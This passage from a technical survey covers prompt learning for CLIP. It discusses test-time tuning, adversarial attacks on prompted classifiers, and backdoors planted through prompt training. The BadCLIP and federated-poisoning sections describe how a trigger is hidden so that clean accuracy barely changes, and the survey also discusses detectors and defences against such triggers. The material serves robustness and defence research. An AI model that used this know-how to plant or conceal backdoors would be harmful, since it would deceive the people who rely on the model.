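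Training on the target dataset helped much more than using a prompt learned on another dataset. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 61.1% over the nine datasets. With 16 labelled images per class, CoCoOp averaged 84.2%, CoOp 85.5%, MaPLe 88.7% and PromptSRC 89.7%.

#### When labelled target images help

Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, looked for a way to predict whether such training would help. They compared zero-shot CLIP with MaPLe trained on a few images from each target dataset. Each test used a small random selection of classes, so the accuracies are higher than they would be on the full datasets.

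| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | MaPLe, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 22.40% | 31.96% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 28.14% | 77.82% |
| EuroSAT | 47.70% | 75.46% |
| Quickdraw (simple drawings) | 61.54% | 72.54% |
| FGVCAircraft | 80.98% | 79.76% |
| mini-ImageNet | 99.21% | 99.17% |

Their indicator is 1/m_T + 1/m_V − 2, where m_T is the average distance between the class vectors and m_V is the average distance between the classes' mean image vectors. It is large when CLIP places the classes close together. For skin lesions, m_T is 0.561 and m_V is 0.582, so the indicator is 1.50. For mini-ImageNet it is only 0.15, and training did not help.

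Across nine datasets, the indicator's correlation with zero-shot accuracy was −0.71. Three of the datasets had no usable class names, so Brahma and colleagues assigned them an arbitrary m_T of 0.1. For the six datasets in the table, the correlation is about −0.94, but six is a small sample. A large indicator doesn't guarantee a good result. MaPLe gained almost 10 points on skin lesions but still misclassified two thirds of the images.

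#### WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the training and test images come from different real-world sources. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) used three of them. Camelyon17 has tissue samples from different hospitals, iWildCam has animals photographed by different camera traps, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years.

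Their prompt is a 30-pixel-wide frame of learned pixel values that they add to the edges of every image. It has 2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840 trainable values, and the text prompt stays fixed. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new sources.

| Method | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 52.7 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 26.8 |
| Learned pixel frame | 89.8 | 51.7 | 32.9 | 58.1 |
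| Linear probe | 84.9 | 66.7 | 36.3 | 62.6 |

The frame did best on tissue samples, where it also beat full fine-tuning by 6.5 points. Zero-shot CLIP was close to chance on that dataset, which has only two classes, tissue with a tumour and tissue without. The linear probe beat the frame on the other two datasets, by 15 points on iWildCam.

Bahng and colleagues argue that prompts are less likely to pick up spurious correlations because the model stays frozen. However, a linear probe also leaves CLIP frozen. Their pixel frame trailed the probe by an average of 4.9 points on 12 ordinary datasets and by 4.5 points on WILDS, so the gap barely changed when the source of the images did. A pixel frame works differently from context vectors, so these results don't show how CoOp or MaPLe would perform on WILDS.

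### Tuning the prompt on each test image

All these methods fix their trained parameters before the test images arrive. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) instead adjusts the prompt to each image, without any labels. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, introduced it with the following procedure:

1. Create N random variations ("views") of the image, for example by cropping it.
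2. Compute the class probabilities for each view with the current prompt.
3. Keep the fraction ρ of views with the most confident predictions and discard the rest, because a crop may have cut out the object.
4. Average the class probabilities over the remaining views.
5. Change the context vectors so that this average becomes more confident.
6. Classify the image with the new prompt, then start again from the original prompt for the next image.

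The measure of confidence is entropy, which is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. If p̄(y) is the average probability of class y over the remaining views, TPT minimises

L = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y)

Suppose three views of a dog give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, with "cat" as the only alternative. Their entropies are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.69. TPT might discard the third view and average the other two, which gives a "dog" probability of 0.925 and an entropy of 0.27. A prompt update that raises the average to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20.

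Averaging the predictions before computing the entropy pushes them to agree across views. If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.95 on one view and "cat" 0.95 on another, each prediction would have a low entropy of 0.20. Their average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69, so the loss falls only if the predictions move towards the same answer.

#### Results on changed images

TPT uses no training images, yet it raised CLIP's average accuracy under natural distribution shifts by 3.6 points over the single hand-written prompt. That prompt averaged 57.2% on the four variants, so TPT's average would be about 60.8%, slightly above MaPLe's 60.3%. In cross-dataset transfer, TPT performed about as well as CoCoOp.

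TPT's largest gain was 6.9 points on ImageNet-A, where it beat CoOp by 5.1 points. If the 3.6-point average weights the four variants equally, TPT gained an average of about 2.5 points on the other three. Wang and colleagues' ensemble of 80 hand-written prompts gained 2.6 points on those three, so TPT's advantage over an ensemble seems to come almost entirely from ImageNet-A. This may be because some crops zoom in on objects that are small or surrounded by clutter in the full photograph.

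TPT also requires a lot of computation. Like CoCoOp, it has to encode every class name again for each image, but it also has to encode all the views and run a backward pass through the text encoder.

#### Confident mistakes

The loss does not depend on which answer is correct. In the example with two classes, an average probability of 0.05 for "dog" has the same entropy as one of 0.95. If the most confident views of a dog give "cat" the higher average probability, TPT makes the model more confident in that wrong answer.

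Discarding uncertain views doesn't always prevent this. *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) found that the model's confidence on a view doesn't reliably indicate whether its prediction is right, because the model may focus on the wrong part of the image. Its method keeps all the views but counts some more than others. It also adjusts a small low-rank correction to the model's weights instead of changing the prompt.

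Lowering the entropy can make TPT's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy, even when it predicts the right class. Researchers are still revising the objective. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to correct biases in the procedure, and *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) re-examines the loss for its effect on calibration.

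Tuning a prompt may not be the best use of the views. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) proposes MTA, which uses only the vectors that CLIP's encoders have already produced. It finds the point around which the views' image vectors cluster most densely, so that outlying crops have little influence, and compares that point with the class vectors. MTA was more accurate than test-time prompt tuning and much faster, since it needs no gradients and no new text prompts. It also works with prompts that a user has already trained.

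## How attackers make a prompted model misclassify

Besides natural changes such as sketches and fog, a prompted model may face attacks. An attacker can alter an image after training to create an adversarial image, or interfere with prompt training, which can plant a backdoor.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In most tests of CLIP, the attacker tries to cause any misclassification and has a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With ε = 1/255, each value can change by at most one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. People can't see such a change, but the attacker can make it to all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image.

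In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and prompts and can compute gradients through them. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model to make an adversarial image and then uses that image against another model. Attacks on prompted CLIP models often fall between the two, because OpenAI published the encoders and the learned prompt vectors may be the only part the attacker doesn't know.

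Researchers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything, including the prompts and any defence. *R-TPT* (2025), which proposes a defence, uses adversarial images made on the original CLIP, arguing that real attackers wouldn't know how the user had adapted it. The second assumption makes the attack easier to resist, so scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

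### Searching for the most harmful change

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, resembles prompt training with the roles reversed. CoOp keeps the image fixed and changes the context vectors to lower the loss. PGD keeps the model fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. If I is the image and y its correct class, one step is

I_{k+1} = Π[ I_k + α · sign(∇_I L(I_k, y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel value's gradient, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024), α and ε are both 1/255 and the attack takes 100 steps, so the first step uses the whole budget and later steps change which values go up and which go down.

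In the earlier example of the dog and the cat, a shift of 0.04 in the difference between the cosines was enough to flip the answer. With 150,528 pixel values, each value has to contribute less than 0.0000003 to that shift on average. PGD changes each value in the direction that makes these contributions add up, while the effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel. If the two class vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, turning the image vector x by only 3.6 degrees is enough to produce the shift.

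PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or uninformative gradients, so a model that withstands it isn't necessarily robust. AutoAttack reduces this risk by running several attacks that set their step sizes automatically, including one that uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all the attacks fail. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) says AutoAttack is generally recognised as the strongest attack on images.

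### How much accuracy CLIP loses

Liu and colleagues attacked zero-shot CLIP with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 1.15 |
| Caltech101 | 85.66 | 14.67 |
| OxfordPets | 87.44 | 1.04 |
| Flowers102 | 65.46 | 1.14 |
| SUN397 | 58.50 | 1.14 |
| StanfordCars | 52.02 | 0.02 |
| FGVCAircraft | 20.10 | 0.00 |

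The attack lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 58.5 points, while natural changes of style and source lowered zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.6 points on the four ImageNet variants. On OxfordPets, CLIP's accuracy under attack fell below the 2.7% expected from guessing at random among the 37 breeds, so the attack steers the model away from the right answer rather than merely hiding it.

CLIP was about equally accurate on unaltered pet and Caltech101 images, but under attack it kept much more of its accuracy on Caltech101. This is probably because an image's cosine similarities to the prompts for two dog breeds are closer together than those for two unrelated objects, so a smaller shift is enough to make CLIP confuse the breeds.

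Accuracy also fell sharply in other measurements, but how much remained varied. Zhou, Bai and colleagues used 100 steps against the ViT-B/32 encoder, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.16% to 0.79%. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), also with 100 steps, ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.41% to 3.78%, and the average over 15 other datasets fell from 62.54% to 7.85%. In the same paper, CLIP still scored 12.02% on pets, although the attack used ten times as many steps as Liu and colleagues'. Differences in the encoder or the attack's settings could explain this.

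Allowing larger perturbations removes most of the remaining accuracy. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 reduced accuracy on flowers, cars and aircraft to 0.00%.

### Do learned prompts resist attack?

Robustness tests rarely include CoOp, CoCoOp or MaPLe in their original form. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested a version of MaPLe trained on adversarial images, but not the original. The evidence that ordinary learned prompts are fragile is therefore indirect.

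The closest evidence comes from test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which adjusts a text prompt to each image. *R-TPT* tested TPT on the ViT-B/16 encoder against a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. Although the attacker did not know about the tuning, TPT's accuracy was 0.0% on seven of eight datasets, the same as zero-shot CLIP's.

The results for the eighth dataset, aircraft, appear to contain an error. Every method has the same accuracy on adversarial aircraft images as on unaltered ones, which raises TPT's published average from 0 to 2.9%. The paper's ResNet-50 results have the same problem, with zero-shot CLIP at 15.7% on both unaltered and adversarial images. *SS-TPT* (2026) also reports 15.7% for unaltered aircraft images, but 0.0% for adversarial ones. Across the ten datasets in *SS-TPT*, TPT raised average robust accuracy from 0.8% to only 1.3%.

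Training on ordinary images doesn't reliably help either, even when it changes the whole model. Zhou, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders on unaltered ImageNet images, and robust accuracy rose from 0.79% to 3.88%. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, was an exception, where it rose from 9.32% to 63.93%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes, it rose only from 4.59% to 6.53%.

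Keeping the prompt secret probably offers little protection. *R-TPT* tested CLIP on the texture dataset with adversarial images made using six templates, including "a toy [CLASS]" and "art of the [CLASS]", and CLIP remained vulnerable to all of them. This evidence applies less directly to CoOp, because learned context vectors could move the class vectors further than a change of template does.

### Why a text prompt can't undo the damage

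An attack changes the image vector before CLIP compares it with the class vectors. A CoOp prompt affects only the class vectors, which are the same for every image, while the attacker can move each image vector in a different direction. A new prompt might correct one attacked picture of a dog, but it can't adapt to each picture, and an attacker who knows the new prompt can search for a new change to the image.

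The mathematics shows which part of the problem a text prompt can affect. Let m = x · (w_dog − w_cat) be the difference between the two cosines, with all vectors scaled to length 1. For a small budget, the most an attacker can reduce m is approximately

ε · Σ_j | (∂x/∂I_j) · (w_dog − w_cat) |

where the sum runs over the pixel values I_j. The first factor, ∂x/∂I_j, describes how the image vector responds to a pixel, and it depends on the image encoder. A text prompt can change only the second factor. It could choose class vectors that differ mainly in directions where pixels have little effect, but those vectors would still have to tell dogs from cats. CoOp's training on unaltered images doesn't reward such a choice.

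MaPLe's image prompts can also change the first factor. Ordinary MaPLe training doesn't reward lower sensitivity to pixels either, but training on adversarial images does. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024), with adversarial training on 16 shots, text prompts averaged 6.42% robust accuracy, while MaPLe's linked prompts reached 32.98%.

Text prompts can still recover part of the accuracy lost to attacks in some tests. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that a trained text prompt raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 6.6% to 19.9%.

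How much a prompt can repair also depends on how far the attacker has moved the image vector. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, so it leaves the vector just beyond the boundary between two classes. *R-TPT* found that TPT raised accuracy under DeepFool from 0.4% to 10.8% on flowers with the ResNet-50 encoder. Under PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the answer has flipped, accuracy was 0.0% with and without TPT.

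#### When the prompt depends on the image

In CoCoOp, an adversarial image changes the class vectors as well as the image vector, because the Meta-Net uses the image vector to compute the shift it adds to the context vectors. The attack therefore alters both vectors in each cosine similarity, and a white-box attacker can combine the gradients computed through both.

CoCoOp trains the Meta-Net only on unaltered images, so it has no examples of how an attack changes the image vector. With such examples, it could in principle learn to correct the change. TPT can even reinforce the mistake if the attack has changed the predicted class for most views of the image.

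### Attacks on unseen models and images

An attacker can fool a model without having its exact encoder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023), both white-box and transfer attacks sharply reduced zero-shot CLIP's accuracy. Images made on CLIP models with transformer encoders also fooled models with convolutional ones, and a large public version of CLIP was the most useful single model to attack from. Transfer usually weakens an attack, though. In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, defended models were generally more robust against transferred images than against white-box PGD.

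PGD has to search for a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to generate such patterns by reversing contrastive training. The pattern is meant to push an image's vector away from its own caption and towards unrelated ones. Earlier universal attacks that used only the images transferred poorly to other models. The paper mainly tests the attack on tasks such as matching images with captions, so its success rates don't directly measure the risk to a prompted classifier.

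In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024), one universal patch lowered the ViT-B/16 encoder's classification accuracy on the NUS-WIDE photo collection from 77.85% to 12.15%. An earlier method, AdvCLIP, lowered it to 49.65%. A patch can make large changes to a small area, so these figures aren't comparable with results at ε = 1/255.

Attackers with access to the text could also alter it. Zhou, Bai and colleagues replaced one word in each class prompt, usually in the class name. Accuracy fell from 88.56% to 79.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.16% to 13.65% on ImageNet, which has many more classes to confuse. Attacking only the image reduced accuracy further on both datasets. It is also the more realistic threat for most classifiers, because the user supplies the picture and the operator controls the class names.

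### Backdoors in learned prompts

A backdoor adds a new weakness to a model, unlike a universal perturbation, which exploits an existing one. The backdoored model works normally until an image contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, and then it gives the attacker's chosen answer. *BAPLe++* (2026), which studies backdoors in medical models, explains that the attacker plants this response during training by mixing a small share of poisoned examples with clean ones.

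Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP through prompt learning, without changing its encoders. In their scenario, a customer pays a malicious company to train a prompt. The company needs only 16 images per class. It trains the prompt together with a trigger, a faint noise pattern, so that the model classifies clean images correctly but gives one fixed answer for any image with the trigger.

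BadCLIP uses a network like CoCoOp's Meta-Net, so the trigger can affect the class vectors as well as the image vector. With a fixed prompt such as CoOp's, the class vectors are the same with or without the trigger. Bai and colleagues argue that changing both makes the attack stronger and helps it work on new classes.

Models backdoored with BadCLIP assigned the attacker's chosen class to 99.52% of triggered images from base classes and 99.02% from new classes, averaged over 11 datasets. The attack therefore worked almost as well on classes that weren't used to train the backdoor. Bai and colleagues report that it also transferred well to other datasets and to images in other styles.

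BadCLIP is hard to detect from its accuracy on clean images. It averaged 79.55% on base classes, 0.92 points below CoCoOp, and 69.86% on new classes, 1.83 points below. The largest drop was on OxfordPets' new classes, where BadCLIP scored 84.03% and CoCoOp scored 97.69%. Without that dataset, the average gap on new classes is only 0.65 points. A customer would notice the drop on pets only by testing classes that weren't in the training data.

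In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked at what the trigger does inside such a model. The image vectors of clean and triggered pictures largely overlapped in their plots, but the Meta-Net's outputs for triggered pictures formed one tight cluster, so a small change to the image vector caused a large change to the class vectors.

#### Prompts trained by many parties

In federated prompt learning, several parties train a prompt on their own images and send only the learned vectors to a server, which averages them. This keeps the images private, but the server's operator can't see whether someone has poisoned the training data.

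Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, adapted BadCLIP to this setting and made a quarter of the parties malicious. The table shows accuracy on clean images and the percentage of triggered images that the model classified as the attacker intended. FLAME was on average the best of four existing defences they tried.

| Dataset | Clean, no attack | Clean, under attack | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, FLAME | Triggered, SABRE-FL |
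|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| OxfordPets | 94.5 | 94.2 | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| DTD | 65.2 | 65.6 | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| FGVCAircraft | 32.3 | 32.8 | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Food101 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Averaging malicious prompts with those from honest parties makes the backdoor attack weaker than when one company controls all the training. It still succeeded on almost every aircraft picture that contained the trigger. When at least half of the parties were malicious, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on most datasets.

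SABRE-FL trains a detector to distinguish the image vectors of clean pictures from those of triggered ones. Each party sends its image vectors to the server, which excludes the parties whose vectors are most suspicious. The detector was trained on Caltech101 and worked on all five datasets in the table.

Khan and colleagues report that clean and triggered image vectors separate clearly, which seems to contradict Jindal and colleagues' plots, but both can be right. The Meta-Net receives only the image vector, so it could not map triggered pictures to a separate cluster unless their vectors differed consistently from those of clean pictures. This difference can be too small to see in a two-dimensional plot and still be enough for a detector that uses all 512 numbers.

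A more serious weakness is that the defence relies on vectors sent by the parties it is meant to police. A malicious party could train on triggered images but send the server vectors from clean ones. The server also has to assume an upper limit on the number of malicious parties, and every party has to share more than its prompt.

#### Inspecting a finished model

CLIP-Inspector checks a model for backdoors after delivery, using the model's weights and 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task. For each candidate class, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign all those images to that class. If such a pattern is much easier to find for one class than for the others, the model probably has a backdoor. By default, CLIP-Inspector flags a model when its most suspicious class scores at least two standard deviations above the average across classes.

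Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 CoCoOp-based models across ten datasets, and it correctly classified 47 of them (94%) as clean or backdoored. The tests covered BadCLIP and three older backdoor attacks that the team had adapted to prompt learning. If each dataset contributed one clean model and one for each attack, 40 of the 50 models had backdoors, and labeling every model as backdoored would have been 80% accurate.

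The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids that problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5. CLIP-Inspector scored 0.973, while two older methods scored 0.495 and 0.687. The older methods look for triggers that change only a few pixels, but BadCLIP's trigger covers the whole image.

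The list of candidate classes has to include the attacker's chosen class, and it can't be too short. With four or fewer classes, no score can be two standard deviations above the average, so the default rule would never flag a model that only separates tumours from healthy tissue. An auditor could avoid this by adding other class names to the list, since the prompt accepts any name.

Clean models also have universal perturbations, which the search could mistake for backdoors. The search runs for only 32 steps, which seems to help because a planted trigger is easier to find than one of these perturbations. A longer or stronger search might also find effective patterns for clean classes and raise false alarms.

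An auditor can also use the recovered pattern to repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labeled images and trained the model briefly on them. The attack's success rate fell below 10%, and accuracy on clean images stayed within one point of its original value.

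## Training prompts on adversarial images

Adversarial prompt tuning trains a prompt on adversarial images with their correct labels, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. It applies adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, but updates only the prompt.

### An attack inside every training step

The method minimises the loss under the worst change the attacker could make:

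min_v E_(I, y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(I + δ, y; v) ]

Here v stands for the prompt vectors, δ for the change to image I, and E for the average over the training images. Each training step first approximates the inner maximum by running a short PGD attack against the current prompt. It then keeps the altered images fixed and updates v to lower the loss on them. The next step needs a new attack because the prompt has changed.

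In the dog-and-cat example, an attack that lowers the dog's cosine from 0.30 to 0.28 and raises the cat's from 0.27 to 0.29 increases the loss from 0.05 to 1.31. The derivative with respect to the dog's cosine goes from −4.7 to −73, so the altered image's gradient on the prompt is about 15 times as large as the original's.

Much of the extra computation in adversarial prompt training comes from generating the adversarial images. CoOp never computes gradients through the image encoder, but PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through it at every attack step. Most methods therefore use only two or three attack steps in training, though they use 100 in testing.

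Scores from different papers are hard to compare because some methods start from an image encoder that already resists attacks. This encoder usually comes from TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose whole image encoder was adversarially trained on ImageNet. Scores also depend on whether the attacker in the test knew the learned prompt.

| Method | Prompts in | Starting encoder | Attacker knows the prompt |
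|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPT | text encoder | unmodified CLIP, ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14 | no |
| APT | text encoder | TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | yes |
| AdvVP | image encoder and pixels | unmodified CLIP, ViT-B/32 | yes |
| AdvMaPLe, FAP | both encoders | unmodified CLIP, ViT-B/32 | yes |
| ADAPT | text encoder, or both | TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | yes |

### Text prompts: AdvPT and APT

AdvPT, from *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, attacks each training image once instead of repeatedly and stores the resulting image vectors. It then trains 32 context vectors on the stored vectors with CoOp's loss, without using the image encoder. On the pets dataset, this took less than a tenth as long as ordinary adversarial training.

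In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images with the ViT-B/16 encoder, AdvPT raised CLIP's accuracy from 6.6% to 19.9% on attacked images and from 66.1% to 69.1% on clean ones. The attack was 40-step PGD with a very large budget of 16/255. Undefended CLIP's 6.6% is still higher than the 1.15% Liu and colleagues measured at 1/255, probably because this version of PGD only pushes the image vector away from its original position, without aiming at a wrong class.

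AdvPT was much less robust to AutoAttack, which uses the class prompts, than to PGD. Across eight datasets and two encoders, its robust accuracy ranged from 19.9% to 68.7% under PGD and from 3.3% to 29.5% under AutoAttack. Even in the AutoAttack tests, the attacker did not know the learned prompt.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the classifier's prompt. They attacked CLIP using each of six prompts, then classified the altered images with each of the six. The attack was almost always strongest when the two prompts matched, and a mismatch raised robust accuracy by up to 3.3 points. Worst-case robust accuracy also depended on the wording of the classifier's prompt. It was 10.55% with "this is a photo of a [CLASS]" and 8.53% with random letters in front of the class name.

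Li and colleagues' method, APT, is CoOp trained on adversarial images. It takes three attack steps of size 2ε/3, just enough in total to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. They also tried attacking a fixed hand-written prompt, which would let them reuse the image vectors much as AdvPT does, but this was much less effective than attacking the latest prompt.

A single learned vector in front of the class name raised clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points at ε = 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets. The gains vary a lot between datasets. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial prompt tuning (APT) with 16 shots raised robust accuracy on ImageNet only from 10.28% to 12.17%. On cars, APT raised robust accuracy from 0.92% to 7.82% and clean accuracy from 10.33%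 to 32.98%.

These results depend on the TeCoA encoder, because adversarially trained text prompts gave unmodified CLIP little robustness even at the smaller budget of 1/255. APT therefore supplements adversarial training of the encoder rather than replacing it.

### Prompts in the image encoder

Image-side prompts can change how an attack affects the image vector, so they could improve robustness even with unmodified CLIP. AdvVP trains a frame of pixels around the picture and a few vectors in the image encoder, and keeps the hand-written text prompt. AdvMaPLe trains MaPLe's linked text and image prompts on adversarial images, and AdvVLP does the same without the link.

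*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* compares them with its own method, FAP. The table gives average accuracies (%) over 11 datasets, with 16 images per base class, ε = 1/255 and 100-step PGD. The standard deviations, over three runs, are for robust accuracy on new classes.

| Method | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 31.68 | 14.43 | 30.39 | 13.36 ± 2.80 |
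| AdvVLP | 58.95 | 32.37 | 46.92 | 21.61 ± 3.86 |
| AdvMaPLe | 60.38 | 30.69 | 46.18 | 20.25 ± 3.39 |
| FAP | 70.52 | 38.05 | 49.58 | 21.86 ± 2.57 |

AdvMaPLe is slightly less robust than the unlinked version, so linking the encoders brings no visible benefit here. FAP is clearly better on base classes, but on new classes the three methods with prompts in both encoders differ in robust accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

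Some of the low averages come from training runs that failed completely. With 16 shots, AdvVP's clean accuracy on the pets dataset averaged 56.40% with a standard deviation of 38.18 points. Those figures would result from two runs at about 83% and one at about 2%, roughly chance for 37 breeds. The researchers traced a similar failure on the texture dataset to poor clean accuracy at the start of training. Adversarial training worked after they first trained the prompt on unaltered images.

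FAP builds this remedy into its loss:

L = L_CE(clean) + λ · (cos(x, x̃) + 1) · D_KL

The first term is CoOp's loss on the original image. D_KL compares the class probabilities for the adversarial image with those for the original. The factor in brackets is smaller when the two image vectors, x and x̃, point in different directions. FAP therefore trains the model to give both images the same class probabilities without requiring their vectors to match. In an ablation, adding this factor raised robust accuracy on new classes from 21.18% to 23.65%, a gain that is again within the variation between runs.

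A loss that rewards equal predictions has a useless solution. If the text prompts made all class vectors identical, every image would get the same probabilities and D_KL would be zero. The researchers saw training move toward such a solution, with the robust loss dropping to zero early while the clean loss stayed high. They prevented this by reversing MaPLe's maps so that the image prompts generate the text prompts, which constrains the text prompts more. This reversal had lowered accuracy in Khattak and colleagues' tests on clean images.

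### Tuning the whole image encoder

*Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retested FAP with a TeCoA encoder as the starting point. The original test and the retest both used ViT-B/32, ε = 1/255, 16 shots, 100-step PGD and the same 11 datasets, so comparing them shows what the encoder contributes.

| Encoder and prompt | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
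|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP, FAP | 70.52 | 38.05 | 49.58 | 21.86 |
| TeCoA, hand-written prompts | 54.38 | 40.07 | 55.57 | 41.64 |
| TeCoA, APT | 71.45 | 55.30 | 43.97 | 31.68 |
| TeCoA, FAP | 72.36 | 57.27 | 56.62 | 43.34 |

With hand-written prompts and no images from the task, TeCoA is slightly more robust than FAP on unmodified CLIP for base classes, and almost twice as robust for new ones. FAP has higher clean accuracy on the base classes. Combining the two gives the best result on every measure.

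Robust encoders are less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, the hand-written prompt gets 62.10% accuracy with unmodified CLIP and 55.16% with a TeCoA encoder for ε = 1/255. For ε = 4/255 it gets 39.63%, evidently with a separate encoder trained for the larger budget.

FARE also tunes the whole image encoder, but without labels. It trains the encoder to keep its vectors for adversarial images close to the original CLIP's vectors for the clean versions. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ten datasets at 4/255, FARE with hand-written prompts reached 51.84% clean and 20.95% robust accuracy on new classes, compared with 38.08% and 14.90% for TeCoA. The 6-point difference in robust accuracy is larger than the gain from any prompt method they trained on TeCoA. A larger TeCoA encoder, ViT-L/14, reached 40.04%.

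Prompts take less computing time to train, but mainly because they need fewer images. Training AdvVP on all of ImageNet took 49.9 days on one graphics card, although it has only 0.24 million trainable values. FAP took 0.71 days with 16 images per class and transferred to other datasets about equally well, with robust accuracy of 25.06% against 25.21%. FAP's robust accuracy fell to about 18% under AutoAttack. A user who downloads a robust encoder avoids the long training and can use the same encoder for every task.

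Training on adversarial images from the start may improve robustness even more. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained a CLIP-like model this way on web-scale data and report robust accuracy on ImageNet about 20% above that of the previous best models.

### Changing the loss or the number of prompts

APT trains prompts only on adversarial images, which can lower clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues' method, CAPT, trains prompts in both encoders with cross-entropy on clean images. Two further loss terms pull the predictions for adversarial images towards the clean predictions of the prompted model and of a frozen CLIP. In their ablation on cars, training on adversarial images alone gave 44.35% clean and 36.70% robust accuracy, while CAPT gave 76.07% and 35.65%.

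CAPT's results at the larger perturbation budget, ε = 4/255, look too good to accept without replication. With 16 shots on ImageNet, it reports 60.98% clean and 21.73% robust accuracy, compared with 39.63% and 10.28% for the hand-written prompt. Chen and colleagues tested FAP, which also has prompts in both encoders, in the same setting and got 40.32% and 12.06%. CAPT's gains are more ordinary at ε = 1/255, where its clean accuracy is higher than APT's (64.34% against 58.02%) but its robust accuracy is lower (38.93% against 40.83%).

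The formula that balances CAPT's two extra terms is also puzzling. Yang and colleagues describe the weight on the frozen CLIP as a measure of that model's reliability, but as printed, the weight grows with the frozen model's loss. If that loss is 2.0 and the prompted model's is 0.5, the frozen model gets 82% of the weight. The formula may be missing a minus sign.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticize most adversarial prompt tuning for putting prompts in only one encoder. They instead propose adversarial prompt distillation, which trains the prompted model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs.

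*MoAPT* (2025) tests whether APT does better with a longer prompt or with several prompts. Two prompts of 16 vectors were on average 3.88% more robust than one of 32, and four were 4.34% more robust than one of 64. Each pair has the same number of trainable values, so the advantage does not come from size. Lengthening a single prompt brought no clear gain. Going from two prompts to four added only 0.34%, so most of the benefit comes from adding the second prompt.

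### Robustness on new classes

CoOp improves accuracy on the classes it trains on but reduces it on others, and APT has the same effect on robustness. In tests with a TeCoA encoder at 1/255, APT raised robust accuracy by 15 points on base classes and lowered it by 10 on new classes. Someone who plans to add classes later would be safer with the hand-written prompt.

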